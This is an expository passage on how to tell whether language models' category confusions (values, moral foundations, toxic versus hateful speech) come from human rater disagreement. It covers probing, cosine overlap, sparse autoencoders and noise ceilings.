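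Two models chose the reference labels. ValueLlama, a model specialized in values, labelled a large pool of texts, and GPT-4.1-mini relabelled 43,165 of them. The two models agreed on 14,516, from which Chetvergov and colleagues selected 100 high-scoring texts per value. Two people from a team of 12 then labelled each of the 1,000 texts. The raters had a guide with definitions and examples, but could choose only one value per text. They matched the reference label 78.1 percent of the time. Both raters chose the same value for 624 texts, and that value was the reference label for all but 13 of them.

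Chetvergov and colleagues tested 21 models and left one out of the main analysis because it gave too many unusable answers. The other 20 had an average accuracy of 0.683. The best model reached 0.859, which was higher than the raters' rate. This doesn't show that it judges values better than people do, because models set the standard used to measure accuracy.

In 50.9 percent of the 6,153 errors, the model chose a value next to the right one. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, Chetvergov and colleagues shuffled each model's wrong answers, while preserving how often it missed each value and how often it wrongly chose each label. In the shuffled data, the share was 24.4 percent. When a model chose a neighbouring value, the reference label was its second or third choice 87.5 percent of the time.

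If a model had copied human disagreement, its wrong answers would cluster between neighbouring values, because people presumably also hesitate between them. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that a classifier mainly confused related emotions, where raters' labels were also ambiguous. But a model with a poor grasp of two similar ideas would also confuse them more often than two unrelated ones.

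The models' accuracy rose only to 0.706 on the 611 texts for which both raters confirmed the reference label, which implies about 0.65 on the other 389. Eight confusions between particular values that recurred across models also remained in this subset. If the models' errors had reproduced human disagreement, we might expect far fewer of them where people agreed.

The subset of texts that both raters confirmed does not separate clear texts from contested ones. If the two raters' matches with the reference were independent, both would match on 61.0 percent of the texts (0.781 × 0.781), and both actually matched on 61.1 percent. The confirmed texts were therefore hardly any clearer to people than the rest. A third rater would probably match the reference on about 79 percent of them, or at most about 81 percent after allowing for sampling error. The models' gain of 2.3 percentage points on this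 subset is about what another person might show.

One likely reason is that Chetvergov and colleagues may have removed most of the difficult texts by selecting those on which two models agreed. Another is that many of the raters' disagreements with the reference may have been slips, which could happen on any text. In either case, the 611 texts are much like a random sample of the full set, so it is not surprising that they showed the same eight confusions.

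Two matching answers also don't show that the neighbouring value is absent, because raters had to choose one value. If every rater saw both universalism and benevolence in some texts but chose universalism 80 percent of the time, two raters would still both choose it for 64 percent of them.

A better test would use more raters and a less restrictive rating form. In *Whose Values?* (2025), 1,079 people labelled 5,211 social media posts for the same family of values, and predictions personalized to each person matched that person's answers better than other people's answers did. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a model on posts that at least four people had rated. The model's typical error in predicting the consensus was 1.45 points, compared with 1.74 for an individual rater. Where raters could express degrees, the model did not look more confused than a typical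 person, though an average score does not show which values people disagreed about.

### Errors that run in one direction

Models labelled 29.5 percent of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9 percent of the benevolence texts as universalism. Part of this difference arises because they missed universalism more often overall, recognizing 47.5 percent of universalism texts and 81.8 percent of benevolence texts. Even among the texts they missed, however, they labelled more than half of the universalism texts as benevolence and about a sixth of the benevolence texts as universalism. They labelled 16.5 percent of conformity texts as security, but only 1.9 percent of security texts as conformity. They confused stimulation and hedonism at similar rates in both directions, 18.2 and 14.5 percent.

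Chetvergov and colleagues interpret the lopsided pairs as one category collapsing into another, and the even pair as an ambiguous boundary. The distinction is useful, but human labels can be lopsided too. If many people call every kind act benevolence, no matter who benefits, a model could learn the same one-way pattern from their labels.

Deciding between these explanations requires a table of which categories the raters themselves confuse. Such tables exist for other tasks. *CEI* (2026) shows how often two people chose different emotions for the same scenario. Anger and surprise were the most common mismatch. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) gives the probability that one rater chooses a category when another has chosen a different one, using a method that works for any number of raters.

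Researchers need to compare people and models with the same reference label, so neither kind of table would be enough here. If one rater says "universalism" and the other says "benevolence", the disagreement has no direction because neither answer is the starting point. Chetvergov and colleagues collected the necessary labels and say they are in a linked repository, but their paper has no table of human confusions. The raters departed from the reference 21.9 percent of the time on average, for all reasons combined. They would have to find universalism unusually hard to identify to label it as benevolence as often as the models did. That makes it less likely that copying explains the full 29.5 percent, but doesn't rule it out.

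Differences between individual models are better evidence of model confusion. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71 percent of hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66 percent of stimulation texts as hedonism. They can't both be accurately reproducing the same human disagreement. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 percent of universalism texts as benevolence, but the most accurate model, Gemma-4-26B, made most of the recurrent errors comparatively rarely. The boundary between stimulation and hedonism may well be ambiguous, since the average across models suggests that errors are about equally common in both directions, but that average also hides strong and opposite tendencies in individual models.

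The names of the values may explain some of the remaining asymmetry. The models received only a list of names, without the definitions and examples the raters had. "Benevolence" is an everyday word for kindness, whereas "universalism" is closer to a technical term. A model may therefore misinterpret the label while still detecting that the text is about concern for all people.

### Errors that shrink with a clearer definition

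Nakamura and colleagues tried a revised codebook on one task, in which raters decided whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises concerned an opponent's politics or its military. With the new version, agreement among the three raters (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models' agreement with the raters reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than before, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions. Their remaining errors are good candidates for model confusion, since people given the same instructions agreed much more than before.

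The rise among the three raters is hard to interpret because one of them wrote the new codebook and all three had seen the texts before. The online workers provide a cleaner test, because Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned them to the old or the new version. Disagreement among workers fell from 0.42 to 0.29, and their alpha rose from 0.05 to 0.36. Their agreement with the three original raters rose from 60 to 66 percent, but chance could explain that difference. The comparison included only 22 workers and 20 texts from a single task.

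Nakamura and colleagues say the revision added clearer definitions and rules, but in their appendix both versions have the same definition and rules. The main addition is four sample passages with the correct answers. As with Aroyo and Welty's detailed guidelines, these examples may have raised agreement without changing what the raters believed.

He and colleagues tested what kind of clarification models need. Two experts each spent about three hours labelling remarks on which the models had disagreed and explaining their choices, and a model then rewrote the codebook accordingly. For the ten labels with the most disagreement, the F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.57. When a model rewrote the codebook without the experts' help, the score reached only 0.32. The models could apply many of the experts' distinctions once someone had explained them, but could not work them out on their own.

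The same two experts had helped produce the reference labels, so the models may have learned the experts' conventions rather than distinctions other teachers would share. The result still rules out the simple explanation that the models made the original errors because they couldn't tell the labels apart.

Chetvergov and colleagues did not give their models definitions, and they acknowledge that doing so could change which values the models confuse. Repeating the experiment with the raters' guide in the prompt would test this directly. If the models still labelled universalism as benevolence in nearly 30 percent of cases, an unclear label name could no longer explain the error.

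## Measuring category overlap inside a model

A model that labels universalism texts as benevolence may still represent the two differently and only link a category's name to the wrong meaning. Researchers can't tell from its answers, but they might be able to from its activations. Several recent studies have measured how close two categories are inside a model, and their results depend heavily on the researchers' choice of texts, layer and formula.

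### How researchers find a concept direction

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. To get one list for the whole text, researchers can average the lists, keep the largest value at each position in the lists, or use only the last token's list. They do this for texts in the category and for comparison texts outside it.

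The simplest concept direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations, called the difference of means. Researchers usually scale it to a length of 1, because only its orientation matters. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compute directions for care, loyalty and other moral concerns this way, using breaches of social convention as one set of comparison texts.

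The other common way is to train a probe. A linear probe gives each text a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the numbers in the activation. Training adjusts the weights (w) and the constant (b) until texts in the category score high and other texts score low. The trained weights are the concept direction. This direction is usually not the same as the difference of means, because training gives little weight to numbers that vary widely among texts of the same kind, even if their averages differ between the two groups.

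Either kind of direction depends on the quality of its labels and examples. If the labels are majority votes, a "hateful" direction reflects what most raters called hateful, including any careless votes. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) warns that probes also inherit biases from the underlying model. A direction may also fit few of the individual texts well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) checks for this by pairing texts and computing the cosine between each pair's difference and the overall direction. Probes can easily miss unusual examples. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), the self-harm posts that probes overlooked mostly used figurative language or involved law, news or pop culture.

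### A cosine in two dimensions

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that toxic comments averaged (4, 3), hateful comments (3, 4) and neutral comments (0, 0). The difference of means gives the directions (4, 3) and (3, 4), each with a length of 5. To get the cosine, multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the two lengths:

cosine = (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

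By this measure, the two categories nearly coincide. If we replace the neutral comments with angry but harmless ones, such as complaints about a late train, and these average (3, 3), the directions become (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are at right angles, so the cosine is 0, even though the model and the toxic and hateful comments haven't changed. The first cosine was high because toxic and hateful comments are both angrier than neutral ones.

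Cosines are also harder to interpret in a real model than in this example. With 2,048 numbers per activation, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.26 is therefore far more overlap than chance would produce, even though the directions are 75 degrees apart and look nearly independent.

### Distance ratios and shared features

A distance ratio measures overlap without using a direction in the model's representation space. It divides the average distance between texts from different categories by the average distance between texts from the same category. A ratio of 1 means the categories are thoroughly mixed, and a ratio of 1.4 means texts from different categories are, on average, 40 percent further apart than texts from the same category.

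Another approach breaks each activation into parts and counts the parts that two categories share. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as weighted sums:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in a given text. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features, often tens of thousands, but is limited to using a few for each activation. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to something recognizable, such as profanity or a mention of religion.

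The amount of sharing depends on the dictionary. The table shows three ways to write the toxic and hateful averages from the example above.

| Features in the dictionary | Toxic average (4, 3) | Hateful average (3, 4) | Features shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) | 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) | 2 of 2 |
| The same, plus (1, 1) | 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) | 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (0, 1) | 1 of 3 |
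| The same, plus (4, 3) and (3, 4) | 1 × (4, 3) | 1 × (3, 4) | 0 of 2 |

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) found less overlap between categories when the autoencoder had more features. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 most active units in the model Gemma-2-2B, then divided the number of units on all four lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was about 38 percent for the model's own neurons, 18 percent for an autoencoder with roughly 16,000 features, and lower still for one with 65,000. A percentage of shared features therefore means little unless the reader also knows how many features the autoencoder has.

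Shared features can also hide a difference, since a feature may be active in two categories but much stronger in one. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore score, from 0 to 1, how far apart each unit's ranges of activity are for different categories. For parts of speech, the average score was 0.34 for the neurons, 0.54 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.60 for the larger one.

The count can also understate overlap when one category contains another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found widespread absorption in autoencoders trained on images, meaning that a specific feature suppresses the general one. For instance, a "tennis racket" feature might switch off the "tennis" feature. If the same happened with text, a "hateful" feature could switch off a "toxic" feature in comments that are both, and the two categories would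 seem to share little.

Even a feature that reliably distinguishes two groups of texts may respond to something other than their subject. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, searched for features that reacted more to moral phrases than to neutral ones. The moral prompts ended in "is morally", and the neutral ones in phrases such as "is typically". In one dictionary for Llama-3.2-1B, the search found 91 features. The researchers then swapped the endings and measured the features' average activity again:

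| Subject of the prompt | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The features mostly detected the word "morally". An audit that counted them as moral features would have found a large overlap between a prompt about stealing medicine and one about the weather in Paris if both ended in that word. The dictionaries also captured little of what the researchers wanted to compare, which was the difference between the better and worse versions in each pair of phrases. In the median dictionary, the reconstructed activations accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in that difference.

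### Six moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, represents these six separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each foundation, each pairing a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the model's activations over each sentence and trained one probe per foundation at each of the 16 layers, using 32 pairs for training and eight for testing.

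In a middle layer, the six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, and every pair of foundations fell between 0.19 and 0.33. The cosines would be close to 1 if the model had a single direction for everything moral, and close to 0 if it represented the six as unrelated. Probes trained in the same way on six non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) had an average cosine of 0.013. In an untrained copy of the model, the moral directions had a cosine of 0.06, so most of the overlap developed during training.

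This is good evidence that the six directions have something in common, but they may share something other than morality. Moral sentences are often emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study can't separate moral content from emotional charge. Of the six non-moral concepts, only sentiment has much to do with emotion, and there is little reason to expect tense and topic to overlap. A better comparison would use non-moral but emotional concepts, such as fear of spiders and joy at a birthday.

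Each probe only had to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, so the probes' near-perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model distinguishes the foundations from one another either. The care probe might also give high scores to sentences about fairness, which would be a serious confusion if the task were to tell care from fairness.

Another limit is the number of examples. Each probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers but only 64 training sentences, so it can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random, and many different directions will fit equally well. To see how much the directions varied, Reblitz-Richardson drew 200 random samples from the 32 pairs and retrained the probes on each. In the first six layers, the new directions had an average cosine of only 0.74 to 0.80 with the originals. In the later layers, nearly all were above 0.8.

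Instability of this kind makes categories look more distinct than they are. Suppose that random error leaves each measured direction with a cosine of 0.8 to the true one. If the errors for two categories are independent, a true cosine of 0.41 between them shrinks to:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.26

The real loss may be larger or smaller, because resampling the same 32 pairs shows how much the direction depends on those sentences, not whether new sentences would give the same direction. Reblitz-Richardson tried new examples in the larger OLMo-2 7B, recomputing the directions from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and validated, five per foundation. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Within the original dataset, directions for *different* foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method. The "care" direction from one dataset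 was therefore typically more like the "fairness" direction from that dataset than like the "care" direction from the other. Five scenarios give a very noisy average, which explains some of the mismatch, but it is hard to call a direction "care" if it changes this much with the examples.

The choice of neutral text also affected the measured overlap. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six unrelated non-moral concepts with the same set of 40 neutral statements, the average cosine between the concepts' directions rose from 0.013 to 0.53. All six directions led away from the same point, so they partly coincided, as in the two-dimensional example with neutral comments.

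The direction found for a category can also depend on how each text is condensed into one list of numbers. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed two directions for harmful requests in each of four small models. One used the largest value at each position in the list across all of the prompt's tokens, and the other used only the last token. Each direction gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one about 99 percent of the time, but the two directions were 73 degrees apart on average.

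| Directions compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Six unrelated concepts, each with matched neutral texts | 0.01 |
| Six moral foundations, each with matched neutral texts | 0.26 |
| Six unrelated concepts with one shared set of neutral texts | 0.53 |
| The same moral foundation in two datasets | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| "Harmful" with two ways of condensing the prompt | About 0.3 |

These figures come from different models and methods, so small differences between them aren't meaningful. But they show that unrelated concepts can have a higher cosine similarity than two measurements of the same concept. The cosine similarity between "toxic" and "hateful" is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the values that the same procedure gives for unrelated categories and for two measurements of the same category.

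Moral foundations theory also predicts that the foundations that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) should be close to each other, as should those that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). The directions did not fall into these two groups. However, six items can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match could not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

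### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) reported much more overlap. They took 55 narrow categories of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons, from a collection of harmful questions. For each category, they trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ten harmful questions and ten safe prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The probes classified about 90 percent of held-out examples correctly.

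Shah and colleagues used singular value decomposition to see how many independent directions the 55 probes contained. This method finds the line that best accounts for all the directions together, then the line that best accounts for what remains, and so on. In every layer but one, a single line accounted for at least 95 percent of the total. They describe harmfulness as "low-rank", meaning that a few directions, here essentially one, summarize the whole set.

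A formula that Reblitz-Richardson uses makes this result comparable with the moral foundations. If k directions have the same length and the same cosine c with one another, the dominant line accounts for this share of the total:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × c) ÷ k

Six directions with a pairwise cosine of 0.26 give a share of 0.38. The pairwise cosines of 55 directions must average about 0.95 to give a share of 0.95. By this measure, the model represents racial hate and employment scams in nearly the same way.

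The model can probably tell the 55 categories apart, even though the probes overlap. The overlap probably arises because each probe only had to separate harmful questions from Alpaca prompts, and one general direction would be enough to do that for every category. A probe for racial hate, for example, could succeed without using any information about race. To find out whether the model separates the categories, researchers would have to train probes to distinguish one kind of harm from another.

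The shared direction may not represent harm. Harmful questions and Alpaca instructions differ in form as well, and a probe will use any difference that separates them. In the datasets Llorente-Saguer used, every harmful training prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so punctuation alone could separate them almost perfectly until the researcher removed it. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

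Shah and colleagues' own checks support the same conclusion. When they combined their probes and tested them on harmful prompts and mathematics problems from other datasets, average accuracy fell to 65 percent. "Talal", "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the" were among the words that most strongly triggered both the weapons probe in one layer and the data theft probe in another. The probes clustered by the dataset's broader categories no more than chance would predict.

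The dominant direction doesn't contain everything the model encodes about harm. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes still separated the two groups with about 87 percent accuracy. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) compared toxic directions from different layers of GPT-2, an older model, and found several distinct ones. "Low-rank" accurately describes the 55 probes, but it doesn't show that the model represents harm in only one way.

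### Hateful tweets and academic texts

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, directly link overlap inside models to categories that people dispute. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and the much older BERT-large on three pairs of text types, with 100 sentences per type, and expected people to find each successive pair harder to tell apart. They averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence and computed the distance ratio from cosine distances (1 minus the cosine).

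| Texts compared | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hateful and other tweets about the 2020 US election | 1.012 | 1.012 |

The hateful tweets were hardly further from the other tweets than from one another. Ponde and colleagues also tested whether the two groups' activations differed in spread, which can happen even if their averages are the same. For the academic pairs, the difference in spread was much larger than expected by chance. For the tweets, it was about a third as large, and the evidence for it was stronger in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) than in BERT (p = 0.130). Adding an instruction to classify the text as hate speech did not increase the separation.

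Ponde and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of labelling hate speech may have a counterpart in the geometry of language models. The drop from 1.4 to 1.01 is large, but the groups of texts being compared differ in more than how much people disagree about them. Texts about encryption use different words from texts about automata, whereas the tweets all concern one election and share names, hashtags and slang, so any two groups of them would probably be close together. Ponde and colleagues chose a single source so that differences in platform or style wouldn't inflate the separation of the hateful tweets, but they didn't restrict the academic pairs in this way. The ratios also don't consistently follow the expected order, since BERT separated the two branches of computer science slightly better than it separated computer science from Shakespeare.

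The same tweets would provide a better control because they were also studied for which candidate they supported, which people can often tell easily. If tweets for Trump and tweets for Biden also had a ratio near 1.01, the measure would be too insensitive for this kind of text. A ratio of 1.2 would make the hate speech result much more interesting.

There is a mathematical reason to suspect that the measure is blunt. For activations scaled to the same length, with the same total spread in each group, the ratio of average cosine distances is:

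ratio = 1 + D² ÷ (2 × V)

D is the distance between the two groups' averages, and V is the variance within each group, summed over all dimensions. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 dimensions. Suppose activations have a variance of 1 in every dimension, and the groups' averages are 4 apart along one line. The ratio is then 1 + 16 ÷ 5,760, or 1.003. A probe that had learned this line could still classify about 98 percent of texts correctly by placing its threshold halfway between the averages, two standard deviations from each. Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others, so this example isn't an estimate for the tweets, but it shows that a ratio of 1.012 is compatible with excellent separation.

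Other work suggests that probes can find hate speech in averaged or otherwise condensed activations. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) trained linear probes on the output of NV-Embed, a model that turns whole texts into lists of numbers. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, a probe came within two percentage points of a version of the model trained specifically for the task. The texts and model were different, so the tweets might still be harder to classify. Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at the final layer and that a low ratio doesn't make classification impossible.

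The labels raise doubts too. Ponde and colleagues formed their "hate" group from annotations for hateful and offensive speech, and one of the three examples they print is "Worship of dictator trump." Another is a request, with an expletive, for ten good reasons to vote for Trump. Neither attacks people for their race, religion or gender. If many of the 100 tweets are like these, the models may be right to place them close to ordinary campaigning.

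Ponde and colleagues did not measure disagreement about individual tweets, so any of the four causes could explain the overlap they found. Some tweets may both promote a candidate and insult an opponent, so most of their words resemble those of any campaign message. Raters may have been divided about many of the tweets. The models may be unable to distinguish contempt from enthusiasm. Or the distance ratio may have missed a difference that the activations contain.

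### Shared parts and separate categories

All these measurements describe what information the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. Liga and colleagues also studied the parts of a model that produce its verdict. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed by a word or two, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs involved morality, and others involved prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. They tested 14 models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

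They focused on attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. They ran a model on the worse version of a phrase, replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, and measured how much the model's verdict changed. Earlier experiments had identified ten heads in each model that strongly affected moral verdicts. On the new phrases, these heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect whether the subject was moral or not. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is".

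The models used largely the same parts to judge a cruel act and a rude one, but they could still distinguish immorality from bad manners. Liga and colleagues gave the models five examples and asked them to complete the phrase "is a matter of". For 81 to 92 percent of prompts, the models gave the highest probability to the standard that human raters had chosen. The models also used this distinction slightly when judging phrases. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or replacing the direction for moral words weakened the preference for the better version of a moral phrase by 2 to 11 percent, and had less effect on the other phrases.

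Human disagreement can't explain the shared heads, because people found the phrases easy to classify. Five raters judged 242 pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers kept 227. The average moral rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other standards. In the 15 discarded pairs, the raters found a second standard as relevant as the intended one. Researchers would need many more pairs like those 15 to learn whether a model's categories overlap where people's do.

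## Testing whether internal overlap comes from people

Raters disagree about many toxic and hateful comments, unlike the phrases that Liga and colleagues used, so an audit has to test whether the overlap inside a model follows that disagreement. This requires several ratings of each text and an estimate of how closely any model could match ratings that differ from person to person.

### The noise ceiling

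Suppose five people rate how hateful each comment in a large set is, and a researcher correlates their average ratings with a score computed from a model's activations. Even a perfect score would not reach a correlation of 1, because another five people would have given slightly different averages. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation any such score could reach given this variation.

Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, calculated two such benchmarks. They asked 304 Americans how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a certain feature, such as a chiseled jawline. The intraclass version of the ceiling treats each rating as the item's true value plus an independent error. For the average of k raters:

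reliability = V ÷ (V + E ÷ k)

ceiling = √reliability

V is the variance of the true values across items, and E is the variance of the raters' errors. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.3, V makes up 30 percent of the variance in that rater's answers and E makes up 70 percent. With five raters, the reliability of the average is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 5), or 0.68, and the ceiling is 0.83. A model whose score correlates at 0.60 with the average reaches 73 percent of the ceiling.

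The 0.68 is the correlation we would expect between the averages of two separate panels of five. A perfect model adds no error, so it can correlate more strongly with a panel's average than a second panel can, and its ceiling is the square root of 0.68.

The leave-one-out version shows how well a typical rater does by correlating each rater's answers with the average of everyone else's, then averaging the results. In the example, this gives 0.3 ÷ √(0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 4), or 0.44. The model, at 0.60, does better than a typical rater but falls well short of what is possible.

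Adding raters raises the ceiling by making the average rating more precise, so a ceiling close to 1 doesn't mean that people agree. With 20 raters, the ceiling would be 0.95 and the same model would correlate at about 0.69, which is still 73 percent of the ceiling.

Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.74 for women, 0.63 for men and 0.57 for non-binary people. The raters agreed least about non-binary people, so we would expect a lower correlation for them. Taking into account how rater disagreement limits each correlation, Wan and colleagues conclude that the models they tested were least aligned with people's ratings for men.

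A similar benchmark works when people choose between two categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images that pairs of image classifiers confidently put in different categories, then asked 60 people to choose between the two. The four classifiers matched individual people's choices about half the time. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because the two classifiers disagreed on every image and one of them had to differ from each person's choice. Another 17 classifiers, which weren't used to make the images, provide better evidence. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time, so human disagreement can't explain the whole mismatch.

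### Why groups need separate ceilings

The intraclass formula treats every difference between raters as error around one true value, but a reliability of 0.3 could also come from two groups with different standards. Suppose the groups are equally large, ratings by two members of the same group correlate at 0.6, and ratings by members of different groups are unrelated. Two raters chosen at random belong to the same group half the time, so the average correlation is 0.3, and the formula again gives a ceiling of 0.83 for five raters. If all five raters came from one group, the ceiling for predicting that group's view would be 0.94.

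A model that perfectly predicted the combined average would correlate at only 0.71 with either group's settled view. An auditor with only the combined average would call this model nearly perfect, although it represents neither group well.

Separate ceilings require many raters from each group. DICES-350 and the comments Amin and colleagues used have enough, but most toxicity datasets don't. Researchers must also guess which groups matter. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may have agreed less about non-binary people because they had different ideas of what a non-binary person looks like. The formula counts such differences as noise.

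### An audit with invented figures

In a hypothetical dataset, 20 raters judge 1,000 comments as toxic or not and hateful or not. By majority vote, 400 comments are both, 400 are neither, 100 are only toxic and 100 are only hateful. The raters agree unanimously on the comments that are both or neither. For comments in only one category, an average of 40 percent of raters also choose the other category, and the raters agree unanimously on only ten comments of each kind.

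Three imaginary models represent each comment by how strongly it registers as toxic and as hateful:

- **The sharp model** keeps the two categories at right angles and follows the majority vote, so each strength is either 0 or 1.
- **The faithful model** also keeps them at right angles, but each strength equals the share of raters who chose the category.
- **The confused model** follows the majority vote, but its two categories are only 60 degrees apart, so anything that registers as toxic also registers partly as hateful.

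An auditor computes the directions for "toxic" and "hateful" by difference of means. In the sharp model, toxic comments average (1, 0.8) and the rest average (0, 0.2), so the toxic direction is (1, 0.6). The hateful direction is (0.6, 1). The cosine between the two directions is (0.6 + 0.6) ÷ (1 + 0.36), or 0.88, even though the model separates the categories perfectly. The table shows the results when the auditor repeats this with different comments.

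| Comments used | Number | Sharp | Faithful | Confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Agreed subset | 820 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced, with 100 of each kind | 400 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Agreed and balanced, with 10 of each kind | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

To remove the effect of disagreement, the auditor can refit the directions on the agreed subset, but this alone raises the cosine for all three models. The two labels nearly always coincide in that subset, where 800 of the 820 comments are either both toxic and hateful or neither. The auditor therefore also has to balance the comments so that the labels coincide less often.

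Balancing brings the sharp model's cosine down to 0, which shows that its overlap came from co-occurrence in the test comments. The same problem occurs with images. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The directions for "beard" and "necktie" nearly coincide, and pushing an image generator towards "necktie" also adds features such as a moustache. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) attributes such overlap to computing each direction separately from data in which the concepts are correlated. Some methods force the directions apart afterwards, but they are unsuitable for an audit because they lower the cosine whatever caused the overlap.

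After balancing, the faithful and confused models still look alike. The faithful model's toxic direction is (0.8, 0.2) because the model, like people, treats many comments that count as only hateful as partly toxic. The two models differ only when tested on the unanimous comments, where the faithful model's cosine falls to 0 and the confused model's stays at 0.50. The faithful model's drop supports human disagreement as the cause of its overlap.

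Neither outcome is conclusive. Restricting the audit to unanimous comments also removes careless labels, so a fall in overlap could reflect rater error rather than real disagreement. The auditor could check this by asking the same raters to label the comments again. If the overlap persists, the model may be confused because the people who labelled its training data were divided. The audit's raters can't reveal this, but researchers who have the training labels could train one small model on all the labelled examples and another on only the unanimous ones, then compare the overlap.

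In a real audit, directions based on 40 comments would be so noisy that any cosine would shrink towards 0. The auditor should therefore compute the cosine for many random sets of 40 balanced comments, chosen regardless of agreement, and check whether the unanimous comments give a clearly lower one.

Comments that everyone calls hateful but not toxic are also rare. A polite argument that members of some religion should not vote might qualify, but many people would call that toxic too. If every hateful comment is toxic by definition, the auditor can't balance all four kinds and can only test whether the model separates hateful comments from other toxic ones.

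It would help to choose comments more carefully, because ordinary random samples may be useless for distinguishing between explanations. *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of image models, suggests searching for difficult counterexamples, which here would include crude insults that nobody considers hateful. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six neural networks with people's judgments of how different two faces look. No network did significantly better than another on random pairs of computer-generated faces seen from the front, but clear differences appeared on pairs chosen because the networks disagreed about them. All six networks stayed below the noise ceiling on those chosen pairs.

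### Refitting on each group's labels

Suppose ten of the 20 raters strongly believe that hate speech does harm, and these ten include nearly everyone who wanted to add a second category. Their majority vote labels the 180 divided comments both toxic and hateful. If the auditor uses their labels for all 1,000 comments, the sharp model's cosine rises from 0.88 to 1.00. With the other ten raters' labels, it stays at 0.88. The model is the same in both cases, so the cosine differs only because one group's labels overlap more.

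A more informative test is how well each group's directions predict that group's ratings of new comments, as a share of the group's own noise ceiling. If the predictions reach 85 percent for both groups, the activations contain enough information to apply either standard, which would be consistent with a model that has learned about the disagreement. If they reach 85 percent for one group and 50 percent for the other, the model captures the first group's distinctions much better and will look confused to the second group.

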